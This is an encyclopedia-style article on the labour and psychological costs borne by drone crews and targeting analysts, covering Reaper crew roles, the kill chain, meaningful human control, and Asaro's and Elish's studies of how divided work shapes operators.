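# Labour and psychological costs of human operators in drone warfare and algorithmic targeting

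## The people who fly armed drones and choose targets

Drone operators fly military drones, run their sensors or review targets for them. Other personnel, many of them intelligence officers, check the output of targeting algorithms, software that proposes people or places as targets for a human to approve. Both groups work at screens and take part in killing people they know only through images and data. Since about 2010, psychologists, geographers, auditors and journalists have studied how this work affects the people who do it. They have also examined whether operators have enough time, knowledge and authority to control the force they are supposed to control.

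Most of the evidence concerns remotely piloted aircraft, military drones that a crew flies from a distance. The best known are the American MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper. According to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper*, the Reaper has a wingspan of 20 metres and carries up to eight Hellfire missiles, along with guided bombs. The fact sheet lists intelligence collection as the aircraft's primary use and strikes as its secondary one, so a crew spends far more time watching than shooting. Air Force Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026) reports that the Air Force had about 135 Reapers left in May 2026 after losses in the war with Iran, but still kept up 56 "combat lines", surveillance orbits that run around the clock.

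### The course of a mission

Three people make up the crew. The pilot, an officer, controls the aircraft, commands the mission and releases the weapons. The sensor operator, an enlisted airman, runs the cameras and the laser that guides a missile to its target. The political scientist Christine Sixta Rinehart (2026) notes in *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* that some sensor operators join the service at 17, straight from school. The mission intelligence coordinator talks to the unit that the aircraft is supporting and passes on information about terrain, weather and threats. British Reaper crews had the same three roles, according to a lecture on drone warfare (Gresham College, 2020).

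For most of the Reaper's history, one crew launched the aircraft and another flew the mission. A launch and recovery team at an airfield in or near the conflict zone flew the take-off over a direct radio link. Munguia, in *SLR*, an Air Force article on the change to satellite launch, explains that crews took off and landed by hand within line of sight because a satellite link adds a delay. Once the aircraft had climbed, the launch team switched on the aircraft's satellite terminal and handed control to a mission crew in the United States. The geographer Derek Gregory, in *Drone geographies*, traces the connection by satellite from the aircraft to Ramstein Air Base in Germany, then by fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic.

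The forward team is now disappearing. Newer software lets the Reaper take off and land automatically while a distant crew supervises by satellite. The 11th Attack Squadron in Nevada used to teach airmen to launch and land the aircraft by hand. O'Shea reports in *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW* that the squadron flew its first combat mission in October 2025 and now handles every phase of a flight from home. Nieberg (2026) adds in *Air Force reactivates Reaper drone squadron at Nevada base* that the change frees airmen from deployments spent only on takeoffs and landings.

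A crew may then follow a convoy for an afternoon or one man for weeks, building up what the military calls a pattern of life: when he leaves the house, whom he meets and where he sleeps. The aircraft can stay up for more than 20 hours, longer than any crew can work, so operators replace one another during the flight. Task & Purpose's *Details in an Air Force crash report open window on drone flights* (2025) describes this routine in its account of an accident in December 2024. A crew in Missouri was flying a Reaper towards the Mediterranean. About two hours after launch, a pilot who had not been on the day's schedule took over, and a second sensor operator sat down an hour later. The first pilot had just returned to his place when the engine lost all power. The aircraft fell into the sea 23 minutes later.

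When a drone supports troops, a joint terminal attack controller on the ground asks the crew to attack and clears it to fire. In a targeted killing, the crew works from a list of people whom the military or the CIA has already approved as targets. *The Distance Paradox* (Lee, 2019) describes the moment of firing from inside a British control station. The crew members confirm that they are content to proceed, the controller says "Cleared hot", somebody counts down from three, and the pilot squeezes the trigger. The sensor operator keeps the laser on the target while the missile flies. According to a Royal Air Force journal's review of Lee's book *Reaper Force*, British rules of engagement set seven criteria for a strike and left the final decision to the pilot, who could call off the attack at the last minute.

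After a strike, the crew stays to assess the damage, which requires a picture clear enough to establish what the missile hit, who is dead and whether anyone is moving. Crews can zoom in to within roughly ten feet of the strike site, Sixta Rinehart writes, and because the pilot flies back over it, both the pilot and the sensor operator see the dead twice. A bomber crew in the Second World War, by contrast, saw a burning city from several kilometres up and then flew home. When the Reaper's shift over the target ends, the mission crew flies it back towards its base and, under the older arrangement, returns control to the launch team for landing.

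### The people behind the crew

Many others watch the same video or decide where the aircraft goes. Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*, an Air Force account of a single mission, describes a group of imagery analysts who watch the live feed from elsewhere and advise the crew on what it shows, for example whether a figure is a woman holding a child or a man with a gun. An air operations centre sets the task and can change it mid-flight. A second centre, at the crew's wing, handles weather, staffing and equipment.

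Gregory describes military lawyers and senior officers following operations from Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. The lawyers consider whether an attack would be lawful, and they press for what they call a "visual chain of custody", meaning that somebody keeps the target continuously in view until the strike. Commanders can approve or refuse the attack. Lee writes that in the British system an authorising officer and a senior mission intelligence coordinator could also see the feed. A pilot who pulls the trigger has therefore usually heard several other people agree to the strike, an arrangement the philosopher Peter Asaro calls bureaucratised killing.

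According to Gregory, one combat air patrol, a set of four aircraft that watches a place day and night, took 192 people. Of these, 133 worked outside the combat zone and 59 inside it, chiefly launch crews and mechanics. The figure covers all shifts, so far fewer people watch the screen at any one time. *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021) cites a higher count by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, 210 people for an orbit of four Reapers. Both counts include analysts and lawyers, and they are close enough to trust the order of magnitude. At Gregory's ratio, the 56 combat lines of 2026 would need about 10,700 people, although his ratio dates from the years of the Predator, and automatic landing has since reduced the share of staff in the combat zone.

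### The kill chain and the human in the loop

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the whole sequence from finding a target to assessing the strike. American doctrine divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Finding means noticing something that might be a target, and fixing means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. Tracking means keeping it in view. Targeting means choosing a weapon, weighing the risk to bystanders and determining whose approval is needed. Engaging is the strike, and assessing is the second look that the Reaper crew takes afterwards.

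A Reaper crew can take part in nearly all of these. The retired general David Deptula told Nieberg that the Reaper is valuable because the same aircraft can detect a target, track it, check for changes and strike. As a result, the people who fire have often done much of the surveillance themselves.

A targeting algorithm normally comes at the start of the chain. It sorts through more video, phone records or satellite images than analysts could get through and returns candidates, which may be a vehicle in a frame, a building, or a name with a score attached, as with Lavender, the system that Israeli intelligence officers say they used in Gaza. The person who reviews a candidate has not watched the target beforehand, and possibly nobody has. The reviewer has to judge the algorithm's conclusion from whatever evidence comes with it, and how well they can do so depends on how much evidence there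 is and how many minutes they have. Later in the chain, during deliberation, software is also used to estimate how many bystanders a given bomb would be likely to harm.

"Human in the loop" usually means that a machine cannot strike until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. One aircraft can combine the two. When a Reaper lands automatically, its crew is on the loop, ready to take over if something goes wrong. The crew is in the loop for the missile, which does not launch until the pilot fires it. The supervisory part of the work is growing. A single operator can now control up to three Reapers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*.

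The phrase "in the loop" describes where a person sits in a procedure, but not what that person knows or is free to do. It covers both an officer who approves a name after a glance at the screen and a crew that has watched a compound for three weeks. Meaningful human control is the stricter requirement that people decide on the use of force with enough knowledge, time and authority for the decision to be theirs. Governments and campaigners have argued over this requirement for more than a decade in talks on autonomous weapons, without settling how much of each is enough.

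### Four kinds of psychological harm

Researchers distinguish at least four conditions among drone crews that public discussion tends to group together as trauma. These conditions have different causes and need different remedies.

General distress is the broadest measure. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014), an Air Force survey of Predator and Reaper crews, defines it as an unpleasant state with emotional, behavioural, physical and cognitive symptoms, such as anger or sadness, trouble getting along with others, headaches and poor concentration. It measures how bad someone feels, whatever the reason. A sensor operator who sleeps badly after a change of shift and quarrels at home may score high without ever having seen a strike.

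To be diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a person must have experienced or witnessed death, serious injury or the threat of either. Under the diagnostic manual in use at the time of the survey, the person must also have reacted with intense fear, helplessness or horror. The symptoms must last more than a month and fall into three groups: reliving the event, avoiding reminders of it or going emotionally numb, and heightened arousal, such as being easily startled. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, counted an operator as meeting the symptom criteria only with at least one symptom from the first group, three from the second and two from the third, each at moderate strength or worse. A full diagnosis also requires that the symptoms cause marked distress or interfere with work or family life. The description would fit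 a pilot who for months keeps dreaming of one explosion, refuses to talk about it, feels cut off from his family, has given up everything he used to enjoy, cannot sleep and jumps when a door slams.

Burnout is exhaustion and cynicism after prolonged stress at work, and it need not stem from any single event. In the surveys, researchers ask people whether they feel "emotionally drained" or "used up" at the end of the day, and whether they doubt that their work matters. An intelligence coordinator in her second year of rotating nights may answer yes to every question and have no nightmares. More staff and a steadier roster might help her, but they would do much less for the pilot with the recurring dream.

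Moral injury is lasting guilt, shame or loss of trust after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong. It can occur without fear and without any law being broken. A British sensor operator told Lee that he had spent three days canoeing and abseiling with children from his local school and, eighteen hours after getting home, was at work watching a prisoner being beheaded, unable to stop it. Lee does not diagnose him, but this is the kind of event the definition covers. The concept is less settled than the other three, because it has no agreed threshold of symptoms and some in the armed forces dislike the name. Sixta Rinehart reports that the US Marines speak of "inner conflict" instead, to avoid suggesting that the Marine did something unlawful.

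One person can have several of these conditions at once, and their symptoms overlap. Bad sleep, for example, counts towards both distress and PTSD, and an exhausted person may well report it too. A percentage of "traumatised" drone operators therefore means little unless the reader knows which condition the researchers measured and how.

### Far from the front and close to it

Reaper crews on home bases face almost no physical danger from the enemy they watch. When Iran shot down Reapers in 2026, the crews lost only the aircraft and its video feed. They work shifts that Gregory puts at 10 to 12 hours, then drive home. Their strain comes from the long hours, the screen work, what they see and do, and moving between war and family every day.

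The war in Ukraine has made the short-range pilot the most common kind of combat drone operator. These pilots typically sit in a cellar or dugout some kilometres behind the line, wearing video goggles, and steer a small drone with an explosive charge into a vehicle, a trench or a single soldier. The flight lasts minutes and the image breaks off at impact. They work in teams of a handful of people, with few of the analysts and lawyers who support a Reaper crew. Like the crew in Nevada, they kill through a screen, but they can also be killed at work, as infantry can, because enemy units search for drone teams with their own drones and shell those they find. Nearly all the surveys and medical records that researchers have collected come from crews like the one in Nevada.

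## Asaro's account of surveillance labour and bureaucratised killing

Peter Asaro was among the first scholars to study drone operators as workers. In *The Labor of Surveillance and Bureaucratized Killing* (2013), he argues that armed drones have changed the work of pilots, crews, analysts and commanders so much that these people now understand themselves and their work differently. The article appeared in a special issue of the journal *Social Semiotics* on technology, labour and surveillance.

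According to a summary by Collins, Maki and colleagues in *Annotated Bibliography on UAVs and the Social Sciences*, Asaro finds the two usual views of drone warfare at the time too simple. Both concentrate on the "unmanned" aircraft and overlook the operators. Supporters admired a precise machine that kept soldiers out of danger, while critics feared a culture of killing by joystick. Philip Alston, a United Nations investigator, warned in 2010 of a "Playstation" mentality, as Edney-Browne (2017) recounts in *Drone Personnel*.

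### Watching and killing in one job

For most of the history of air power, some people watched a target and others bombed it. A reconnaissance pilot took photographs, an interpreter on the ground studied them, a planner picked an aiming point and a bomber crew flew to it. Early drones fitted this arrangement. Kindervater's history of the technology, which Collins and colleagues summarise, describes American reconnaissance drones in the Cold War and NATO drones over Kosovo that helped crewed aircraft find their targets.

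Once the Predator carried missiles, the crew that had followed a man could also kill him. Kindervater calls this "lethal surveillance". Asaro argues that combining the two roles places a greater cognitive, moral and emotional burden on the operator.

Surveillance is demanding work even when nobody fires. *Surveillance*, an essay in the journal *Social Text*, draws on US Department of Labor descriptions of surveillance jobs, which mention monotony, irregular hours and the need for constant alertness. The essay adds that watchers need the self-discipline not to look away, or to see innocence where the job requires suspicion. A mistake is more serious for a drone crew than for a shop detective, because a missile strike cannot be undone. Crews may also know their targets well by the time they fire. Wayne Phelps, a retired US Marine officer, drew on hundreds of interviews with drone operators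 for a book, and some of them had followed their targets for several months and learned their habits and personalities (reviewed in The Intercept, 2021).

### Taylorism and re-engineering in the control station

Asaro connects this work with two schools of management. One is Taylorism, named after Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who published *The Principles of Scientific Management* in 1911. Taylor timed workers with a stopwatch, broke each job into small movements and looked for the fastest way to do each one. Managers then wrote the method down, trained workers in it and checked that they followed it. Planning moved from the workshop to the office. Managers could replace workers more easily because each task took little time to learn.

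Business process re-engineering came out of American consulting around 1990. Michael Hammer and James Champy, who popularised it, thought companies had split work too finely, so that files spent most of their time waiting on somebody's desk. In one of their examples, a financing request at IBM's credit division passed through a series of specialists and took about six days, although the work itself took 90 minutes. IBM gave the whole request to one generalist with good software, and the time fell to about four hours. A re-engineer starts from the result the organisation wants and rebuilds the process around it, often combining jobs that a Taylorist would keep apart.

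A Taylorist manager would split the work of a Reaper shift into separate, standardised tasks. The pilot would fly, the sensor operator would hold the crosshairs on the target, and an analyst elsewhere would decide whether the object in a man's hand was a rifle. Each would have a checklist and set phrases to use. The manager would time the handovers, count the hours of video delivered, and put any qualified person into any seat. The unscheduled change of pilots in the Missouri crew fits this pattern.

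Someone re-engineering drone operations would ask why one group finds a target and another strikes it, and why an overseas airfield needs its own pilots for take-off and landing. They would give both jobs to one crew, then ask whether one operator could supervise three aircraft. The Air Force has since made all of these changes possible.

Asaro's comparison is better as a description of what the Air Force does to the job than as an explanation of why it does so. Air Force planners may not have had management theory in mind. Armies standardised movements long before Taylor. A Dutch drill manual of 1607, for example, broke the handling of a musket into more than 40 steps. The Air Force also had a technical reason for using separate launch crews, the delay on the satellite link.

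In Asaro's account, the military then reassembles the divided work into professional careers and uses technology to supervise it. The US Air Force at first borrowed most of its drone pilots from crewed aircraft, but from about 2010 it also trained people for drones from the start and gave them their own career path. Supervisors can monitor drone crews unusually closely because nearly everything a crew does takes the form of video, radio traffic or typed messages, which others can follow live and replay. They can watch the same picture as the crew during a mission, which few bomber pilots' superiors ever did.

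### Dividing the decision to kill

Asaro describes a similar division in the decision to use force in what he calls bureaucratised killing. Officials draw up lists of targets, justify them and choose to carry out the strikes, while the chain of command designates particular people as responsible. The Intercept's *David Graeber and the Bureaucratic Utopia of Drone Warfare* describes how this worked for targeted killings under President Obama. White House lawyers set the criteria for a target in classified memos. Intelligence about a person passed through layers of offices at the Pentagon or the CIA before it reached the president. Permission to shoot then went through a military chain of command, while various officials watched the video.

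Asaro thus describes drone work as more combined than older kinds of air war in what the crew experiences, but more divided in who holds authority. The crew goes through the whole sequence, from the target's morning routine to the count of the dead, while authority over it is spread among many people, most of whom see only part of it. In a targeted killing, the crew has not chosen the man it watches die and may not know what evidence put him on the list. A crew that supports troops usually has more say, even if it sees the same things on the screen.

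### How the work shapes the worker

Asaro calls the result a new "subjectivity". Social theorists use this word for the way people understand themselves and their work, which they believe institutions help to shape. New doctors, for example, learn on the ward how much pity to show, which mistakes to confess and what counts as a good day. Drone operators learn similar things from their checklists, rosters and performance reports, and from what colleagues say about them.

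A Utrecht University summary of the article begins with a line from a film that Asaro discusses, in which somebody tells a drone operator that he is not a real pilot. The remark stings because fighter pilots are admired in military aviation, and the operator's job only partly resembles theirs. Elish (2018) reports a related tension in *24/7*, a dissertation based on fieldwork with people involved in Air Force drone operations. Officers presented the work as honourable service while it came to resemble a civilian job.

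According to Collins and colleagues, Asaro also argues that the military treats operators as entrepreneurs. It expects them to raise their own productivity and advance their careers, partly by managing their own mental health. Edney-Browne cites an Air Force study of the traits that drone personnel need, whose researchers recommended recruits who could "compartmentalise" the emotional strain of the job. This makes a way of coping a job qualification, so an operator who cannot stop thinking about a strike after he goes home may conclude that he lacks a professional skill rather than that something was wrong with the strike.

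Asaro also reads the military's medical reports as attempts to keep a workforce productive. This reading has some merit, since the researchers worked for the organisation that needed the crews. But the same measure can serve both the crews and their employer. The Air Force's Human Performance Teams, which Sixta Rinehart describes as a way to reduce operators' stress, may help a pilot to sleep and also keep him on the job. A report's usefulness to managers does not show that the researchers cared only about output. Such documents also do not establish that operators come to see themselves as their employer would like, since some may follow the rules while privately despising them.

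### The evidence behind the article

Asaro based his account of the operators' experience on several recent military stress studies, journalists' reports and Omer Fast's short film *5,000 Feet is the Best* (2011). Each of these sources has weaknesses that affect his argument.

The military studies cover the most people, but they depend on what serving airmen tell military psychologists. Edney-Browne points out that an operator who receives a diagnosis can miss a promotion or be temporarily disqualified, and that secrecy limits whom operators can talk to. Operators may also find it easier to complain about shift work than about killing. The studies are therefore better evidence of whether crews are under strain than of the moral and emotional burden Asaro emphasises.

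Journalists can ask operators about killing directly, but few answer. *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, by Jevglevskaja and Galliott, reports that almost two decades after the Predator's first armed mission, only a handful of airmen had told their stories. Security rules forbid crews from discussing mission details. Those who speak anyway may have left in anger or have a cause to promote, and nobody knows how closely they resemble those who stay silent.

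Fast's film draws on an interview with a drone pilot and includes fictional scenes, such as the exchange about not being a real pilot. It can suggest what being an operator feels like, and it gave Asaro an account that the surveys could not. But it relies on one man's account, and an artist chose which parts to keep and which to dramatise. Jevglevskaja and Galliott list it among the documentaries that contain first-person opinions, which shows how easily scripted lines can be grouped with testimony.

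This material supports some steps of Asaro's argument better than others. Official descriptions of the kill chain are enough to show that armed forces divide the work, but showing that the division changes how operators see themselves requires detailed accounts from many operators, preferably over time. Rauch and Ansari came closer to this in *Drone Pilots*, which analysed personal diaries kept by Air Force drone personnel.

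Scholars also disagree about the political use of such stories. The philosopher Grégoire Chamayou suspects that the image of the suffering operator makes killing seem heroic even though only one side is at risk. Edney-Browne replies that writers can describe operators' injuries to criticise the drone programme, including its false promises to recruits. Chamayou's suspicion is a good reason to ask who is publicising an operator's story and why, but it has no bearing on whether the operator is ill.

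### Divided work and responsibility

Hannah Arendt wrote about Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, as an official who took part in mass murder from behind a desk. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued that technology and distance made such participation easier. Adams and Barrie make a related criticism of covert drone strikes, which they describe as killing so heavily administered that it has become morally remote.

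Whether dividing the work reduces each person's responsibility depends on what "responsibility" means. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), a study of people who work with intelligent systems, distinguishes role responsibility, the duties for which an organisation holds someone to account, from causal responsibility, that person's own contribution to the outcome. It concludes that when a system is much more capable than its operator, the operator's causal responsibility is almost certain to be small, even if their role makes them fully accountable.

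When a decision is divided among people, each person's causal responsibility depends largely on whether they can stop the process. Suppose a strike needs the consent of a lawyer, a commander and a pilot. If any of them could prevent it by refusing, each consent is decisive, and splitting the decision three ways has not reduced anyone's causal responsibility. But if the commander can replace the pilot, the first pilot's refusal changes very little. Division reduces causal responsibility mainly where people are interchangeable, as they are meant to be in a Taylorist organisation. Even then, the pilot who fires still carries out the strike and may feel no less responsible.

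Dividing the work also reduces what each person knows. *Death by Data* (Fitzgerald, 2025) discusses Daniel Hale, an American intelligence analyst who helped to locate targets through their mobile phones at Bagram Airbase in Afghanistan and later went to prison for leaking documents about the programme. Analysts there often knew a target only as a "selector", a phone number or similar identifier. A whistleblower quoted by Fitzgerald said that analysts sometimes discovered, months or years later, that the phone they had been tracking belonged to the target's mother. If a strike follows from such an error, it kills the wrong person even though the analyst tracked the phone correctly and the crew hit the intended location.

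One whistleblower's account cannot show how common this was. Fitzgerald also cites a leaked Pentagon report which found that, over one five-month period, nearly 90 per cent of those killed were not the intended targets. That figure does not separate cases of mistaken identity from the deaths of people near the intended target, some of whom may have been fighters. The evidence is enough to show that a divided process can hide errors from the people in it, but not how many deaths resulted.

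### Distress in spite of the division

Edney-Browne cites Asaro for the finding that active-duty drone pilots had PTSD about as often as pilots of crewed aircraft, and in some studies more often. Distance and divided labour therefore do not spare operators entirely. The comparison provides little evidence about whether divided labour itself harms them, because pilots of crewed aircraft also work in a divided kill chain, and rotating shifts might account for part of any difference between the two groups.

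Edney-Browne offers two explanations as hypotheses for others to test. The first is that people can develop empathy through a camera, so long surveillance makes the target more human to the crew. The second is that operators come to feel the equipment is almost part of their own bodies, which would make a missile strike feel like their own act. Rauch and Ansari use the phrase "distanciated intimacy" for the closeness that drone technology creates across great distances. On any of these accounts, operators suffer because of what they see and do, and dividing the decision does not protect them from this.

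Comparing people within the same kill chain would be more informative. Imagery analysts watch the same video as the crew but do not fire, while a pilot who has just come on shift may fire at someone others have followed for weeks. If watching causes most of the distress, the analysts should suffer as much as the crew, but if firing does, the pilot should suffer more than the analysts. Asaro's account implies that people who do both suffer most. It is also possible that those who see everything but have no say suffer most, in which case the division of labour would itself be a cause of distress.

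### Military bureaucracy before the drone

Killing in war was bureaucratic long before the Predator drone. In the Second World War, committees chose cities and factories to bomb, photographic interpreters studied the damage, and mathematicians calculated how many aircraft to send. Elish traces the organisation of drone operations to ideas about command and control that the American military developed after 1945. Fitzgerald describes an early attempt at automation during the Vietnam War, Operation Igloo White, in which aircraft dropped electronic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail so that bombers could attack wherever a signal appeared, though the crews had little idea who or what had set it off.

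*Not so remote drone warfare* extends the objection to distance by rejecting the view that French drone crews' remoteness is new or makes them indifferent. Its author had been in contact with these crews since 2013. France stationed its drone pilots in the Sahel, where they were fighting. Distance and divided work are evidently separate, since a country can divide the work while keeping its crews much closer to the fighting.

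Most of this history is compatible with Asaro's claim, which, as Collins and colleagues present it, is that drones broke down an older separation between surveillance and killing *within* the bureaucracy. Neither the committees of 1943 nor the bomber crews watched the people under the bombs, whereas a Reaper crew, which belongs to an equally large organisation, watches its victims closely. Snipers also study a person before they shoot, but seldom for weeks, and rarely with lawyers and senior officers seeing the same view. The combination is unusual, although each part of it has precedents. Asaro's phrase "radical transformations" describes the daily work of air crews better than it describes military bureaucracy in general.

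### Review as a restraint

Dividing a decision among lawyers, analysts and pilots can also prevent deaths, because any of them may spot a mistake in time. A soldier who comes under fire in a street has no such help. This kind of bureaucracy also slows killing down and leaves a record of who approved it. The Intercept reports that the layers of procedure around American drone strikes were meant to provide accountability and control, and that in May 2013 Obama promised to strike only with "near-certainty" that no civilians would be harmed.

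Several reviewers provide more protection against mistakes when they judge independently. Suppose each of five reviewers catches half of all mistaken targets. If they judge independently, only one mistake in 32 gets past all five. If they all rely on the same blurred video and the same analyst's description, whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the rest, and up to half the mistakes may get through. Fitzgerald, drawing on work by Kenneth Werbin, describes this problem in intelligence databases. One analyst tags a person as a security risk and others confirm it. The number of confirmations then looks like evidence, while the reason for the first tag becomes hard to trace.

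Reviewers also need the power to intervene. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", distinguishes an information loop, which keeps people aware of what is happening, from a control loop, in which their actions feed back into the system. An officer who watches a drone's video but cannot halt the attack is only in the information loop, so counting everyone who follows a strike overstates how many people can restrain it.

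Even reviewers with real power can only apply the rules that their superiors set. In April 2015 the White House admitted that a drone strike had accidentally killed hostages, including the American aid worker Warren Weinstein. Soon afterwards, according to The Intercept, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Obama had secretly exempted strikes in Pakistan from the rule that a target must pose an imminent threat. A lawyer reviewing those strikes could have checked every file conscientiously under a standard that the public did not know had changed.

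This makes the number of signatures on a strike poor evidence of care, but it doesn't refute the case for review, and removing the lawyers would hardly make strikes more careful. Better evidence would be how often reviewers refuse, on what grounds, and whether anyone overrules them. Secrecy makes this evidence hard to get, because outsiders can learn the rules more easily than the details of any particular strike.

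### From drone crews to data work

Later writers have applied the study of military labour to people who handle data. Wall and Monahan (2011), in *Surveillance and violence from afar*, had already warned that drone systems may reduce very different people to a few categories that suit the operators' needs and biases. Asaro also moved in this direction in a 2017 version of his article, quoted by Fitzgerald, which describes a "fast-paced multimedia and social media environment of intelligence gathering and killing". Fitzgerald remarks that if the word "killing" were replaced, this could describe a job in digital advertising.

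Fitzgerald builds on Karl Marx's idea of abstraction. In Marx's account, industrial capitalism ignores the particulars of a person's work and treats it as a quantity of average labour, measurable in hours. Workers become alienated from what they make, from their own activity and from one another. Fitzgerald sees a similar process in algorithmic targeting, affecting both the target and the analyst. Software turns a person's calls and movements into a score or a location, and the analyst's judgement becomes one more unit of output. An Israeli analyst whom Fitzgerald quotes compared his unit to a factory and said that superiors judged its members by the number of targets they produced. This kind of production quota is closer to Taylor's steel mill than anything in a Reaper crew's routine is.

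Algorithmic targeting also removes part of what Asaro described, because someone reviewing targets chosen by software has not watched the person beforehand and may never see the strike. Asaro attributed operators' distress to the merging of surveillance and killing, and applying that explanation to these reviewers would require further evidence. His account of divided decisions still fits easily, with software now performing one of the steps.

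Fitzgerald is scornful of rules that hold an individual accountable for such decisions. The software processes more data than a person can follow and speeds up the killing, so human oversight becomes an illusion that helps make the system respectable. When a strike goes wrong, officials can blame the technology and promise a better version, which treats error as a normal part of the process. The criticism is persuasive where a reviewer has seconds and no independent evidence. It is weaker as a claim about human review in general, because an armed force could give each reviewer an hour, the original recordings and the right to refuse. The force would then lose much of the speed for which it bought the software, and whether commanders would accept that depends more on their priorities than on human cognition.

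Fitzgerald also extends responsibility to the commercial users of data-driven systems, whose activity helps to train models that may end up in weapons, and argues that they have a duty to act together against such systems. Spreading responsibility this widely could dilute it, as in any bureaucracy, and make the commander who ordered a strike seem less responsible. Fitzgerald relies here on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that people who contribute to an unjust system share a duty to change it, but that this does not lessen the guilt of those who directly do wrong.

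## What fieldwork and strike investigations show about the division of work

Asaro worked from other people's reports, whereas Elish did fieldwork for her dissertation. She spent fourteen months between 2010 and 2015 at six locations in the United States, among people who deployed, planned or assessed Air Force drone operations. She interviewed serving and retired officers, some enlisted airmen, defence contractors and engineers. She also attended trade conferences, job fairs and protests, sat in on robotics classes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and volunteered for six months with a group that promotes the civilian drone industry.

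She never saw a mission, and talks with the Air Force about a joint project in which she would have interviewed pilots failed. Pentagon rules on research with military personnel restricted her more than the journalists she met, some of whom had better access to bases. She could look at control stations used for training, but could not watch a training session or read the manuals, which partly belonged to private contractors. To protect her sources, she merged several of them into single characters and gave the bases false names, so nobody can check an individual account. Most of her sources were officers, and many wanted to improve the standing of drone pilots. Her work is therefore better evidence of how officers understand their jobs than of what happens during a strike.

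### What automation did to the pilot

Predator pilots began with very low status. In one story that Elish heard but could not confirm, colleagues hung a banner reading "Leper Colony" over the trailer where the first Nevada crews worked. In another, fighter pilots who had to shoot down Predators that had lost their satellite link painted Predator silhouettes on their own jets, as if they had beaten an enemy.

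The Air Force's personnel system reinforced the jokes. Officers must keep getting promoted or leave, and promotion depends on following a recognised career track. Drone pilots had no such track for the first ten years of missions flown from the United States. Many of the pilots the Air Force borrowed from other aircraft in that period came against their will, and people in the service described them to Elish as "the dregs".

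A dispute over a medal made the question of drone crews' status public. In February 2013 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, announced a Distinguished Warfare Medal for people who had changed the course of a battle from afar. It would have ranked above the Bronze Star, which soldiers can earn for bravery under fire. Veterans' groups objected, military blogs mocked it as the "Nintendo medal", and Panetta's successor withdrew it within months. The Pentagon later introduced a small letter R, for "remote", to pin to existing medals. Eric Mathewson, a colonel who had commanded drone crews, had argued that valour means doing what is right for the right reasons, whether or not it involves risking one's life, but the Pentagon kept physical risk as the test for its combat medals.

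Elish argues that automation changed the pilot's skill without removing the need for it. Her main evidence is Timothy Cullen's doctoral study at MIT. Cullen, an Air Force officer, observed Reaper pilots and sensor operators in training at Holloman Air Force Base, New Mexico, in 2010. The trainees called their central task "building a picture". Even on scripted exercises, they often asked what an object on the screen was. To find out, they had to consult ground commanders, intelligence analysts and others in the Middle East and the United States.

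The manufacturer designed the Predator's control station as a self-contained unit, with no way for the crew to hold a conversation with others on the mission. Crews added text chat and voice links themselves, and one commander built relationships with units in Afghanistan so that his pilots would understand what the troops were doing. The first crews had no manual from the manufacturer and had to teach one another. Cullen set out to show that crews take an active part in war, and the Air Force removed parts of his thesis before publication, so his account may flatter the crews. But they would have had little reason to add the links if the equipment could have done the job alone.

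In *(Dis)Placed Workers*, a conference paper from the same fieldwork, Elish (2018) compares this change with the one Shoshana Zuboff described in her 1988 study of computerised workplaces. The workers Zuboff studied had known a process through direct experience of machines or people, and had to learn to run it through symbols on a screen. A drone pilot likewise relies less on the feel of an aircraft and more on judging what other people report. Superiors who can watch the same video may also be tempted to meddle. Elish repeats a journalist's account that General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in the Kosovo war, watched the drone video and called a subordinate to ask when he would deal with two Serbian tanks by a bridge.

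Automation had unsettled pilots before drones. Steven Fino, an Air Force officer who wrote a history of automation in fighter aircraft, found a 1952 remark in *Life* magazine that the men who flew fighters were becoming more like scientists than pilots. Unlike drone operators, though, those men were still in the aircraft. Fino told Elish that the Air Force had probably obscured problems of identity by calling drone operators "pilots", and that another title might have helped to resolve them.

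The new division of work also separated people who used to meet. A retired mechanic at one base described how a ground crew handed a fighter jet to its pilot before take-off and took it back after landing. After the base switched to Reapers, the aircraft were in the Middle East, mostly looked after by contractors, and the pilots worked out of sight behind a wall. At another base, a squadron commander said his staff called their shifts "making the donuts", after a television advertisement about a baker who gets up every morning to do the same job.

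Both bases had links with the Air National Guard, the part-time force that also serves the American states. Guard members who fly drones receive normal basic pay, but housing allowances and flight bonuses begin only after thirty days of active duty. The Air Force can therefore save money by keeping their service just under thirty days, and two of the men Elish interviewed felt the Air Force was taking advantage of them.

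Researchers report that many enlisted sensor operators regard the job as a good posting, while pilots have tended to regard it as a dead end. Yet when Elish was writing, every former Air Force crew member who had publicly condemned the work was a sensor operator. She suggests that officers have more reason to find meaning in the work because they have committed themselves to a career. If so, studies of officers will tend to understate discontent among crews.

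### The convoy in Uruzgan

Fieldwork of this kind cannot show how a crew's picture of a scene leads to a decision to kill. The fullest public record of that process concerns an American attack in the Afghan province of Uruzgan on 21 February 2010. Major General Timothy McHale investigated the attack for the US military, and the journalist David Cloud obtained the file of more than 2,000 pages under freedom of information law. It includes interviews, messages and a transcript of the conversation in the Predator's control station. Elish analyses it in her dissertation, and Gregory reconstructs the night's events in a long essay that begins with *Under Afghan Skies (1)* on Geographical Imaginations.

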